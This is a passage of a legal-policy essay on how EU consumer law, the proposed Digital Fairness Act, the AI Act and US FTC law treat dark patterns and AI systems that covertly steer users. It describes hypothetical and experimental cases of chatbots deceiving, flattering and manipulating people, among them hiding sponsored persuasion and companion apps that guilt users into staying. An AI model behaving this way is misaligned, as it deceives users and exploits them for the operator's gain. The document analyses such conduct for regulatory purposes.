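The blacklist in force today is Annex I of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*. One entry bans falsely stating that a product or offer will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush consumers into a decision. Suppose a mattress shop's website has a clock that counts down to the end of a sale but restarts every night. Screenshots from three or four days would prove most of the case. The entry also refers to the trader's purpose, but a clock like this has few uses besides rushing consumers. The authority doesn't have to show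 that the clock led anyone to buy a mattress.

The blacklist also bans traders from reselling event tickets that they bought with software designed to get around limits on how many one person can buy. The EU added this entry through an amending directive, which Parltrack summarises. An authority can enforce the ban without showing that the reseller distorted the buyer's decision. That might be hard to show, because a fan who pays €180 for a resold €60 ticket may know exactly what she is buying and from whom.

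Lawmakers still consider harm when they write a blacklist, but they do so in advance and for the whole market, much as the FTC does when it declares a practice unfair by rule. As a result, the list will sometimes ban a fake deadline that influenced nobody or miss a new trick that fits none of its entries.

The UCPD's list is also closed. According to the directive's preamble, the listed practices are the only ones authorities can treat as unfair without a case-by-case assessment, and only new EU legislation can change the list. This helps explain why the Court of Justice would not rule that Compass Banca's sales method was unfair in all circumstances.

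### What would trigger the proposed rules

The Digital Fairness Act would keep and extend the blacklist. Its Annex I contains 52 practices, ten of them dark patterns, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The dark patterns include pre-ticked boxes for paid extras, fake notifications, and false claims about how many people are buying a product. They also include repeatedly asking customers to reconsider cancelling, which could affect the familiar "are you sure?" message, according to National Law Review.

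The European Commission could update the list of dark patterns itself through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. New entries could then take effect much sooner than they do now, but the Commission would be writing part of a law that it also enforces in the largest cases.

A chapter on "digital fairness", separate from the blacklist, contains more detailed rules. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking one of them is an unfair practice in itself, and National Law Review explains that an authority would not have to show a likely effect on the average consumer's decision. For example, a free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed to continue. A streaming service that didn't get this agreement would be in breach even if the customer had meant to keep the service.

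That does not make effects irrelevant throughout the chapter, because some of its articles refer to effects in their own conditions.

| Provision | Subject | What an authority would have to show about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I | 52 listed practices, including ten dark patterns | Nothing beyond what the entry describes |
| Article 10 | Manipulative interfaces in general | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort economic behaviour |
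| Article 13 | Personalised prices for known minors and vulnerable people | Harm is reasonably likely |
| Articles 14 to 16 | Virtual currencies, loot boxes, and paying to win or progress in games | Nothing |
| Article 17 | Features that keep people using a product | The product is designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or foreseeably does so |
| Articles 20 to 24 | Free trials, renewals and cancellation | Nothing |

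Article 13 has an explicit harm condition. It would ban prices based on profiling (the automated analysis of someone's personal data) if they are reasonably likely to cause harm. The ban would apply only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or is vulnerable because of age, credulity, disability or personal circumstances. techUK, a British technology trade association, describes the last category as misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgement, and complains that the Commission has not clarified what it includes.

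Suppose a retailer learns from a man's messages that his wife has just died, and its pricing system charges him €33 for a kettle that other customers get for €28. Article 13 refers to harm, not "significant" harm as the AI Act does, so a loss of €5 might be enough.

A harm condition is useful here because the same technique has good and bad uses. The kind of profile that raises a widower's price can also lower a student's. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) notes that student and senior discounts would remain lawful. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so a retailer that did not know the man was widowed could charge him €33 without breaching Article 13.

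Article 17 would apply to digital products that are designed to encourage "compulsive or excessive" use, or that foreseeably do so. Adults would have to be able to switch off four kinds of feature, as Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains:

- autoplay and other content without regular stopping points;
- notifications unconnected with the user's own activity;
- rewards for using the product more often or at set times; and
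- simulated personal relationships.

Minors should not have these features at all, although the proposed EU KIDS Act would replace this rule for many services.

An authority applying Article 17 would not have to show that anyone's health or finances had suffered. However, the proposal does not define "compulsive or excessive", and it is hard to call use excessive without some idea of what it is too much for. For example, a woman's running app might count how many days in a row she has run. On day 200 her knee hurts, but she runs anyway to keep the count going. If "excessive" means more than is good for her, the authority would have to consider harm after all to decide whether her use is excessive. If it means more than she wants, the rule concerns her control over her time, and it would apply equally if her knees were healthy but she would rather have stayed in bed.

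Foreseeability should be easier to establish. National Law Review points out that a company's own data may be decisive, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase the time people spend will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

### Whether Article 10 restores the distortion test

Article 10 is the general ban on dark patterns, and would cover designs that the blacklist doesn't mention. It would apply to every trader that targets EU consumers, including the many retailers that Article 25 of the DSA leaves out. According to William Fry, it would ban any online interface that is likely to deceive people, manipulate them or "otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour".

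If material distortion still means changing what people decide, as it does under the UCPD, Article 5(4)(c) gives an authority little help with a design that neither deceives nor manipulates. The authority would no longer have to prove distortion as a separate condition of unfairness, but it would still have to prove it to establish a breach of Article 10. It would probably no longer have to show a lapse in professional diligence.

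It is less clear whether deception alone is enough, because the word "otherwise" is as ambiguous here as in the DSA. Suppose a flight-comparison site shows a progress bar for eight seconds with the words "searching 400 airlines", although it already has the results. The bar deceives people about how much searching the site is doing, but it may not affect which flight they buy. If deception alone is enough, the site is in breach. If not, an authority would have to show that the wait made people more willing to book.

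Lawyers' summaries of the article already differ on whether a practice must change a consumer's decision to be banned. *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* describes it as a ban on deceiving or manipulating consumers "into decisions they would not otherwise take", which would require a changed decision in every case. William Fry's summary, like the wording of the DSA, can be read as banning deception even when it changes no decision.

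The word "manipulate" also causes difficulty, because a truthful design that nobody responds to hardly manipulates anyone, whereas a false statement is false even if everyone ignores it. On either reading, an authority relying on manipulation would therefore probably need some evidence of a likely effect. Article 10 brings back a distortion test for many truthful designs, and the proposal most clearly omits such a test in the blacklist.

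### A false "only 1 left" notice

Suppose an online shop sells a phone-charging cable for €4. The page says "only 1 left", and the warehouse holds 6,000.

Under the UCPD, an authority would look first at the blacklist. The entry on limited time doesn't quite fit, because the shop's claim is about quantity. The authority could argue that a product about to sell out is available only for a very limited time, and a court might well agree. Another entry covers materially inaccurate information about the possibility of finding a product, but only if the trader intends to sell on worse terms than normal market conditions, and €4 is an ordinary price here.

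If neither entry applies, the authority can use the ban on misleading actions, which covers false information about availability. It would then have to show that the notice was likely to change the average consumer's decision. The low price is no defence in itself, as the UPC case from Hungary shows. But the shop could use it to argue that hardly anyone compares prices for a €4 cable, so the people who bought one would have done so anyway.

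Sales records could show how many sales the notice produced. If 6% of 50,000 visitors who saw the notice bought a cable, against 5% of 50,000 similar visitors who didn't, the notice produced about 500 sales. Without such records, the authority would have to rely on what is generally known about scarcity. It would probably still win, since the notice has no obvious function except to hurry people.

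Under the proposal, the shop's argument about cheap cables would be irrelevant. The blacklist would cover the notice directly, and the authority would only have to compare the notice with the stock records. The shop would have a weak defence if it replied that one cable really was left in the warehouse nearest the customer, because the entry covers ambiguous claims as well as false ones, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

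Article 34 would also let a court or authority order the shop to disclose how the notice was designed, how it worked and how it affected consumers, and a refusal could count against the shop.

The same strictness could be hard on an honest shop. Suppose the notice was true on Monday, but a delivery arrived on Tuesday and a software fault kept the old number on the page until Friday. If the entry does not require intent, the shop has used a blacklisted practice. An authority could reasonably respond with a warning or a very small fine.

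### How common the practices are and what they cost

The case for banning these practices in advance depends heavily on the total damage they do. TechCentral.ie reports that the European Commission estimates the cost of manipulative tactics at €10.3 billion a year. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year.

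The larger figure must include savings from curbing more than manipulative tactics, because a law against a practice cannot save people more than the practice costs them. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* attributes the savings to preventing unnecessarily high prices and unwanted subscriptions.

Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* cites earlier Commission figures. A 2022 study found that 97% of the most popular websites and apps used at least one dark pattern, and a 2024 review estimated that harmful online practices cost at least €7.9 billion a year. The current estimates are over 80% and €10.3 billion, but these changes can't be read as improvement or deterioration without knowing that the Commission measured the same things each time.

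Even €13.7 billion is only about €30 per person across the EU's population. Few authorities would call a loss that small significant harm in an individual case, which is a good reason to weigh such losses once, for everybody, rather than case by case. The totals are less helpful in deciding which practices to blacklist, because false scarcity might account for much of the cost and buttons that shame people for declining an offer might account for almost none.

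### Vague wording and overlapping laws

Much of the industry would have preferred no new law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told the Commission that "there is no absence of rules" and that the problem was uneven enforcement. EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok also argued during the consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms. Since the proposal appeared, the business association BusinessEurope has warned that it would duplicate requirements and reduce legal certainty, according to Sostav's *Еврокомиссия предложила штрафовать онлайн-компании за привлечение пользователей*, a Russian report based on Reuters.

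The companies are largely right that the conduct is already unlawful, as the false notice about the cable is. But EUobserver replies that existing law has failed because proving manipulation takes years, while companies introduce new manipulative features faster than regulators can deal with the old ones. If enforcement is the problem, a rule whose breach is easier to prove is one way to improve it. This argument supports the blacklist much more than Article 10, under which an authority might still spend years proving an effect.

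The DFA would also replace the UCPD, which would reduce the duplication. But the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act would remain, and would prevail over the DFA in a conflict. According to National Law Review, a social network could face three separate tracks of supervision for closely related conduct. Goodwin (2025) had already complained that EU laws describe dark patterns with several verbs, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert", and that this confuses companies and risks parallel enforcement. The DFA's Article 10 stays close to the DSA's wording, but it refers to economic behaviour where the DSA refers to free and informed decisions, so courts would have another variant to interpret.

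techUK calls the general definition of dark patterns "somewhat vague" and treats the blacklist as the remedy. The combination is sensible. As *The dark patterns policy of tomorrow*, a chapter from Maastricht University Press, explains, open principles can cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. They also give companies with good lawyers room to argue, and smaller companies may break them by accident. A small shop can check its website against ten listed designs in an afternoon. It would find it much harder to work out whether its loyalty scheme encourages "excessive" use.

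### Designs missing from the list

Other critics think the list is too short. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, had asked for bans on fake scarcity, misleading consent interfaces, hidden opt-outs and emotionally manipulative framing. The proposal clearly bans fake scarcity. It covers emotional framing only in part, by banning the shaming of people for their choices, and it apparently leaves misleading consent interfaces mostly to data protection law.

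A chatbot that detects that a customer is lonely and flatters her until she buys something also uses emotional framing, but it uses no fixed phrase or button that lawmakers could describe in a blacklist. They could add an entry for "flattery", but it would also cover a shop assistant who tells a customer that a coat suits her. To act against the chatbot, an authority would need to rely on Article 10 or the general clause, with evidence about the particular conversation or system.

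DSA Observatory (2026) proposes solving the problem by changing the general clause. Under its concept of "digital professional diligence", a trader would fall short by exploiting digital asymmetry, roughly the advantage a company has from controlling the interface and the data. This would cover the chatbot's flattery more easily than a list would, but it might also cover a great deal of ordinary online selling, because nearly every online shop knows more about its customers than they know about it.

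The critics also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. EDRi wants companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests to show that they comply. DIGITALEUROPE objects that reversing the burden would make companies defensive and lead them to do more than the law requires. Article 34 is a compromise, since it leaves the burden on the authority but lets the authority obtain the company's evidence. How well that works will depend on what companies have measured, because a company that never tested its design may have little to disclose.

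### A switch or a ban

The most heated criticism has come from members of the European Parliament who consider Article 17 too weak. The Brussels Times reports that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate on the proposal for the Greens, called offering only an opt-out from addictive design a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objected that a switch hidden in the settings makes users responsible for resisting designs that companies built to undermine their choices. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

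Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the opt-out as proportionate. She said many consumers want these features and that the Commission wants "choice and transparency" for adults. Broadcasters had told the Commission in April that autoplay and recommendations were not inherently harmful and were important to their revenue, according to News Ghana's *European Media Giants Warn EU Digital Law Must Target Big Tech*.

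Virkkunen's argument is good against banning autoplay for adults. It is weaker against the Social Democrats' alternative of switching autoplay off by default, because people who want it could still turn it on. The two rules differ mainly for people who never open the settings. Since Article 17 applies only to products that encourage compulsive or excessive use, it seems odd to rely on the people most affected to find the switch. But if "excessive" turns out to cover most video services, the Social Democrats' default would inconvenience millions of people who have no trouble with autoplay.

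Article 17 could weaken the case against some designs. Esposito and Ferreira argue that the UCPD already prohibits many of the techniques that keep people scrolling. Their argument would still apply under the DFA, which would carry over the rules they rely on. But a platform that provided the switch could reply that lawmakers had considered infinite scroll and decided that a switch was enough. Parliament and the Council could prevent that defence by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not make a design fair under the other rules.

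The proposed Digital Fairness Act has only begun the ordinary legislative procedure. The law is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028, according to Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Until it applies, authorities will have to deal with false stock notices under the UCPD.

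## What the thresholds leave permitted when little is at stake

The false "only 1 left" notice is unlawful under the UCPD, even though a €4 cable matters little to the buyer. Other low-stakes steering can be lawful, depending on the technique and the law that applies. In each of the four invented cases below, an AI system influences the choice.

- Case A: A supermarket's shopping assistant tells a customer that most buyers prefer one of two detergents. It has no such data. The two clean equally well and cost the same, but the supermarket earns more on the one it recommends.
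- Case B: The assistant makes the same false claim about a detergent that costs 30 cents more than an equally good one, and the claim produces ten million purchases.
- Case C: A free video service's algorithm puts the videos that earn the most advertising revenue at the top of each viewer's page. The service tells nobody how it orders them, and viewers enjoy what they watch.
- Case D: A general chatbot with nothing to sell has learned in training to favour certain plans. A man asks whether to spend the afternoon by the lake or in the woods, and it describes the woods so warmly that he goes there. Everything it tells him is true, and he has a pleasant walk.

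In the table, "allowed" means that the law applies but one of its conditions is not met. "Not covered" means that the law does not apply to this kind of business or decision.

| Test | Case A: equal detergents | Case B: 30 cents dearer | Case C: free videos | Case D: afternoon plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| UCPD | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unclear | Not covered |
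| DSA, Article 25 | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear, and only if the service is a platform | Not covered |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Allowed | Probably unlawful | Allowed | Allowed |
| FTC Act, deception | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| DFA (proposal only) | Would be unlawful | Would be unlawful | Unclear | Probably not covered |

### The false claim about detergent

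The customer in case A pays the same price for an equally good product. She suffers no harm, so neither the AI Act's ban nor American unfairness law helps her.

Under the UCPD, an authority has to show that the claim was likely to change the average consumer's choice. This is easier to show when the detergents are equally good, even though their equality also rules out harm. Since neither detergent is better, a claim about what other buyers prefer may be the customer's only reason to choose one over the other.

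The supermarket's one technical argument is that Article 6 of the directive does not expressly include popularity in its list of subjects on which a trader can mislead, such as price and the product's main characteristics. If a court read the list strictly, an authority could fall back on the general clause, since inventing data about customers is not honest market practice. The DFA would probably settle the point, because its blacklist includes false claims about how many people are buying a product.

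In the United States, the FTC would presume the claim is material, though it might choose not to pursue a case about such a cheap product.

Article 25 of the DSA does not apply here, because a supermarket that sells its own stock is not a platform. Even if the assistant worked for a marketplace, Article 25(2) would leave the claim to the UCPD.

### Thirty cents, ten million times

In case B, overpaying by 30 cents on each of ten million purchases adds up to €3 million. A household that buys one bottle a month overpays by €3.60 a year. The €3 million total could decide the case under American unfairness law, but it affects only the penalty under EU consumer law and is probably irrelevant under the AI Act.

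The FTC can add the losses together, as it could for the photo-storage app's customers. The supermarket would argue that customers could see both prices and could have avoided the loss by buying the cheaper bottle, but they had no way to check the claim that made the more expensive one seem worth the money. A false claim also gives customers no benefit to weigh against the injury, so the FTC would probably win.

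Under the AI Act, neither 30 cents nor €3.60 a year is close to a significant loss for one household, so an authority would have to persuade the Court of Justice to consider the group's total loss.

Under the UCPD, the claim would be unlawful even if it had produced only one purchase, just as UPC's wrong date was unlawful though it misled only one customer. An authority therefore doesn't need to add up the losses to find a breach, but the total matters when it sets the fine. If the extra 30 cents is all profit, a fine of €1 million would leave the supermarket €2 million better off.

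### When everything the system says is true

Suppose the supermarket removes the false claim from its assistant in case A. The assistant now says that the favoured detergent smells of lemon, leaves towels soft and comes in an easy-to-pour bottle, but says only that the other product is a detergent. All of this is true, and the customer buys the favoured one.

This version is much harder to challenge. The European Commission says that even accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decisions, so the UCPD may still apply. But, as in Compass Banca, an authority would have to show that the one-sided description distorted customers' decisions. The FTC would have to show that the description left a misleading impression, which is difficult because shop assistants have always praised one product more than another.

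*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) criticises European regulators for treating accuracy as the main measure of a language model's reliability. The paper points out that a model can mislead by oversimplifying or by presenting one view as if everyone shared it, and argues that greater accuracy can make matters worse by encouraging blind trust. The detergent buyer might check the assistant's first three claims, find them correct and stop checking.

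Case C differs from the detergent cases because nobody buys anything. The UCPD applies only if choosing a free video is a transactional decision. This is uncertain even on Esposito and Ferreira's broad reading, because they were writing about how long people keep using a service. An authority would also have to show that viewers would choose differently if they knew how the service ordered the videos.

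If users upload the videos, the service is an online platform, and Article 27 of the DSA may be more useful than Article 25. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. A platform that conceals the role of advertising revenue could breach this duty even if this has no effect on viewers. But once it adds a sentence about that role to its terms, it can keep ordering the videos as before. In the United States, the FTC would have a plausible deception case if the page carried a label such as "chosen to match your taste", but saying nothing about the order probably isn't deceptive.

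The chatbot in case D is permitted for several reasons. The company behind it is a trader, but choosing between a lake and a wood is not a decision about a product, so the UCPD does not apply. The DSA's ban does not apply either, because a private conversation is not information that a platform makes available to the public. The FTC could act if the company advertised its chatbot as neutral, but it would be challenging the advertisement.

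Only the AI Act clearly covers this kind of conversation, but the man had a pleasant walk, and the Act requires significant harm.

Most of these results would stay the same even if the chatbot lied, for example by telling the man that the path round the lake was closed. The UCPD would still be a poor fit because he isn't deciding whether to buy anything, and a wrong answer from a chatbot looks more like a fault in the product than a trick to sell it. Missing a chance to see a lake is also not significant harm.

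### Manipulation that the Commission accepts

The European Commission states in paragraph 134 of its guidelines that manipulative and deceptive systems are in principle outside the AI Act's bans when they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Three of its examples are:

- a music service that infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match their moods, while avoiding too many depressing songs;
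- a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking; and
- a security exercise that sends people fake phishing messages, which imitate attempts to steal passwords or data, to teach them to recognise real ones.

Each example avoids harm in a different way. The music service does no damage because its designers limited the sad songs. It could become harmful if it started keeping unhappy people unhappy because that made them listen longest. The phishing exercise distorts people's behaviour without their knowledge, but only briefly and to educate them.

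The smoking example is odder. People who give up smoking may feel unwell and stressed, and the Commission considers this discomfort "outweighed by the long-term benefits" to their health. Such balancing resembles the third condition of American unfairness law, but Article 5(1)(a) does not mention it. The Commission also observes that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. But the subliminal technique is itself hidden, and the Commission accepts it because the result is good.

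All three systems plausibly benefit the people they influence, but the principle in paragraph 134 does not require any benefit, so the gap in the Act is less benign than these examples make it look. The video service in case C steers people purely for its own revenue, and it is as clearly outside the ban as the chatbot that helps people stop smoking.

### Experiments with shoppers and travellers

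Experiments suggest that such steering often changes people's choices and that most people don't notice it, at least when they have asked a chatbot to help them choose. The gap therefore probably matters in practice.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers scripted ten points where the chatbot would flatter people, favour a brand or otherwise steer them. At one of these points, it recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby. It praised the worse hotel in two or three sentences as "a boutique gem" and described the better one in a single plain sentence.

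Participants who received no warnings went along with 71.7% of the steered suggestions. When an animated dog barked at each suspicious message and participants could dismiss the warning, compliance fell to 53.7%. That drop is a better guide to how well the steering worked than the 71.7% alone, because there was no unsteered group for comparison and people accept many suggestions from neutral advisers too. Some of the drop may reflect people rejecting suggestions they would have liked, but it implies that nearly one suggestion in five succeeded only because nobody had interrupted. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged any steered suggestion as manipulative, although a button for doing so was always available. The hotel also shows that a company could cause small losses like those in case B without stating anything false.

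The same technique can be used when more is at stake. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge towards it. If the cheaper flight costs €90, a traveller who follows that advice pays about €90 more. That matters to most people but would be unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act. Users can defend themselves with a short request. The most effective one the study tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But the test measured what models recommend, not what people buy, and the defence helps only travellers who think of using it.

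*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for the harm threshold. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models.

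| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. About 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so the search page and the neutral chatbot had little effect, but the instruction to persuade had a large effect.

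The covert chatbot led about 18 more participants in every hundred to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. Yet an authority looking for harm would find hardly any. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no worse than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Some people evidently thought less of their choice once they knew what had influenced it, but most were content.

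An authority looking for lies would not do much better, because the chatbots rarely made things up. They mostly praised the sponsored books, added warnings and caveats to the others, or described the others so flatly that they sounded dull. Making the other books look worse predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but the researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so they cannot be sure which caused the effect. These tactics closely resemble the truthful version of the detergent case.

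Distortion would be the easiest of the three to show, because an experiment of this kind supplies much of the evidence that the Compass Banca ruling requires. The UCPD therefore leaves a smaller gap than the AI Act, provided that the authority can run such an experiment or get the results of one from the company.

The results also suggest that the €3 million in case B may overstate the harm, because some customers in a real case would have bought the more expensive detergent anyway. If the false claim was as effective as the openly persuasive chatbot was compared with the search page, about 3.7 million of the ten million purchases would have happened without it, and the overpayment due to the claim would be about €1.9 million. The share could be quite different for detergent than for books, but an authority that bases a fine on the harm done would need an estimate of this kind.

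Two years earlier, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had tested a simpler version in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants talked to a shopping assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 before making a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers told the assistant to favour one product subtly and not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other product had the assistant steered them the opposite way, and 39% did not notice the steering. The effect was weaker, but still present, among those who did notice. If people can recognise steering and still follow it, a rule that covered only hidden influence would still permit much of it.

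The European Commission explains that, under recital 29 of the AI Act, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation "in themselves". An advertisement that manipulates people into significant harm can still fall under the ban, so Werner and colleagues overstated the exclusion when they wrote that the Act explicitly excludes advertising. Promoting a sponsored book or detergent falls outside the ban because the harm is too small, whether or not the promotion is called advertising.

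In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz described an experiment in which they offered almost 2,000 Americans a data protection plan. About 11% accepted it on a neutral screen, 26% when the screen used mild dark patterns and 42% when it used aggressive ones. The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one caused little backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer mild manipulation, which is also the kind least likely to reach a harm threshold.

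### How much a warning helps

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. In the book experiment, a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Telling customers that a book is sponsored does not show them that the chatbot has presented the other books unfairly.

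More specific warnings seem to work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might gain from it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the explanations. Because the objective was harmful, the study did not test low-stakes steering, but the tactics included flattery and appeals to scarcity, which also work for selling everyday products.

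Such a tool could narrow the gap without a new ban. It would have to detect manipulation by a chatbot whose instructions it cannot see. People would also have to tolerate its interruptions, which they might do when choosing a mortgage but probably not when choosing a detergent.

Many people may be exposed to commercial steering. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults in which 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Almost the same share had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. Respondents answered from memory, and not every recommendation is steering. The survey shows how many purchases a biased assistant could influence, but it did not measure how common biased assistants are.

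### Opinions and afternoon plans

Covert steering has been much less effective when people are not asking for help with a choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

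Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary life a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the strong effects in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion.

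These findings make the gap look smaller for political opinions, but not negligible. One percentage point of ten million users is 100,000 people. None of them would suffer significant harm from changing their mind about an economic policy, and consumer law does not cover political opinions.

The findings are less reassuring about shopping. The people in the political experiment already had a view, and the chatbot could try to influence them only once the subject came up. A customer who asks an assistant which detergent to buy raises the subject herself and probably has no strong view. Tadepalli's argument from the lack of visible effects is also weaker here, because outsiders can watch opinion polls but only the company can see which detergents its assistant sells.

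In this respect, the man planning his afternoon is more like the shopper than the voter. He has asked for advice and doesn't much mind whether he goes to the lake or the woods. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. People who follow a chatbot's advice on their careers will presumably also follow its advice on where to walk.

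It is harder to say how often a chatbot would sway his plans without being told to, because the researchers in all of these experiments on covert steering gave the chatbot something to promote. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite DarkBench, a set of tests that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. But those patterns include flattery and claims to have human feelings, which don't necessarily push anyone towards a particular choice. A developer could check for bias by asking its model the same question many thousands of times, swapping the order of the lake and the woods, and counting the answers. No law in the table clearly requires developers to do this for choices this minor.

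## Whether engagement-maximising AI companions reach the thresholds

An AI companion can influence whether a user stops talking and goes to sleep. One late night matters little, but the user faces the same decision every night and may have grown attached to the software.

The European Commission uses companions as examples on both sides of the AI Act's harm threshold. Paragraph 88 of its guidelines describes an app that imitates human speech and emotions and uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings and thoughts. Users become emotionally dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead them to attempt suicide or harm others. The Commission places the companion in paragraph 134 outside the ban. That companion also has a human-like design and uses affective computing, which is software that recognises or simulates emotions. People find it more appealing and use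 it more, but it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

### What separates the two companions

The two designs are nearly the same, since both companions seem human, work on the user's emotions and hold attention. The Commission adds that the harmless one does not manipulate or deceive people in other ways likely to harm them, but the main difference is what happens to the users. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from its plans which of the two it is building. The same app could even be harmless to someone who chats for ten minutes after dinner and dangerous to someone who has stopped seeing friends.

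It is unclear whether dependence is itself a significant harm or only a step towards one. In paragraph 88 it is a step towards suicidal behaviour, which is the harm. In paragraph 134 the Commission lists dependency next to serious harms, as if it were one of them. If dependence is enough, an authority only needs evidence that the companion makes people dependent. Otherwise it also needs evidence of what the dependence leads to.

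For adults, the second reading fits the rest of the guidelines better, because the Commission wants objective and observable effects. Missing a chatbot for a day would hardly qualify, but dependence that keeps someone from working or sleeping would meet the threshold on either reading. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls for the Act to recognise the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. The Act already covers psychological harm without physical harm, so the proposal's useful addition is the explicit mention of dependency.

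The position is clearer for children. In paragraph 116 the Commission lists anxiety and dependency on a service as psychological harms to them. Its example is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long children use it and distorts their understanding of real relationships. The Commission is also concerned that such use displaces activities such as sleep, physical play and time with other people. A companion that is lawful for an adult could therefore be unlawful for a child, although the Commission still allows companies to seek children's engagement in ways that respect their autonomy and safety.

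Many people turn to AI companions because they are lonely, but lonely adults get less protection than children. Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness, so an authority would have to prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision as well as harm. Article 5(1)(b) could protect a lonely man of 80, but only if the companion exploited a weakness due to his age.

### Keeping users after they say goodbye

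Some companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model exchange four pairs of messages with each one and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never replied this way.

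The Flourish result suggests that a companion can work without such replies. But the audit could not establish whether the other companies had written the replies into their products or the models had learned them in training.

The researchers then tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The companion answered either with a polite goodbye or with one of five replies based on those in the audit. Participants could leave at any time by pressing a prominent button.

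| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
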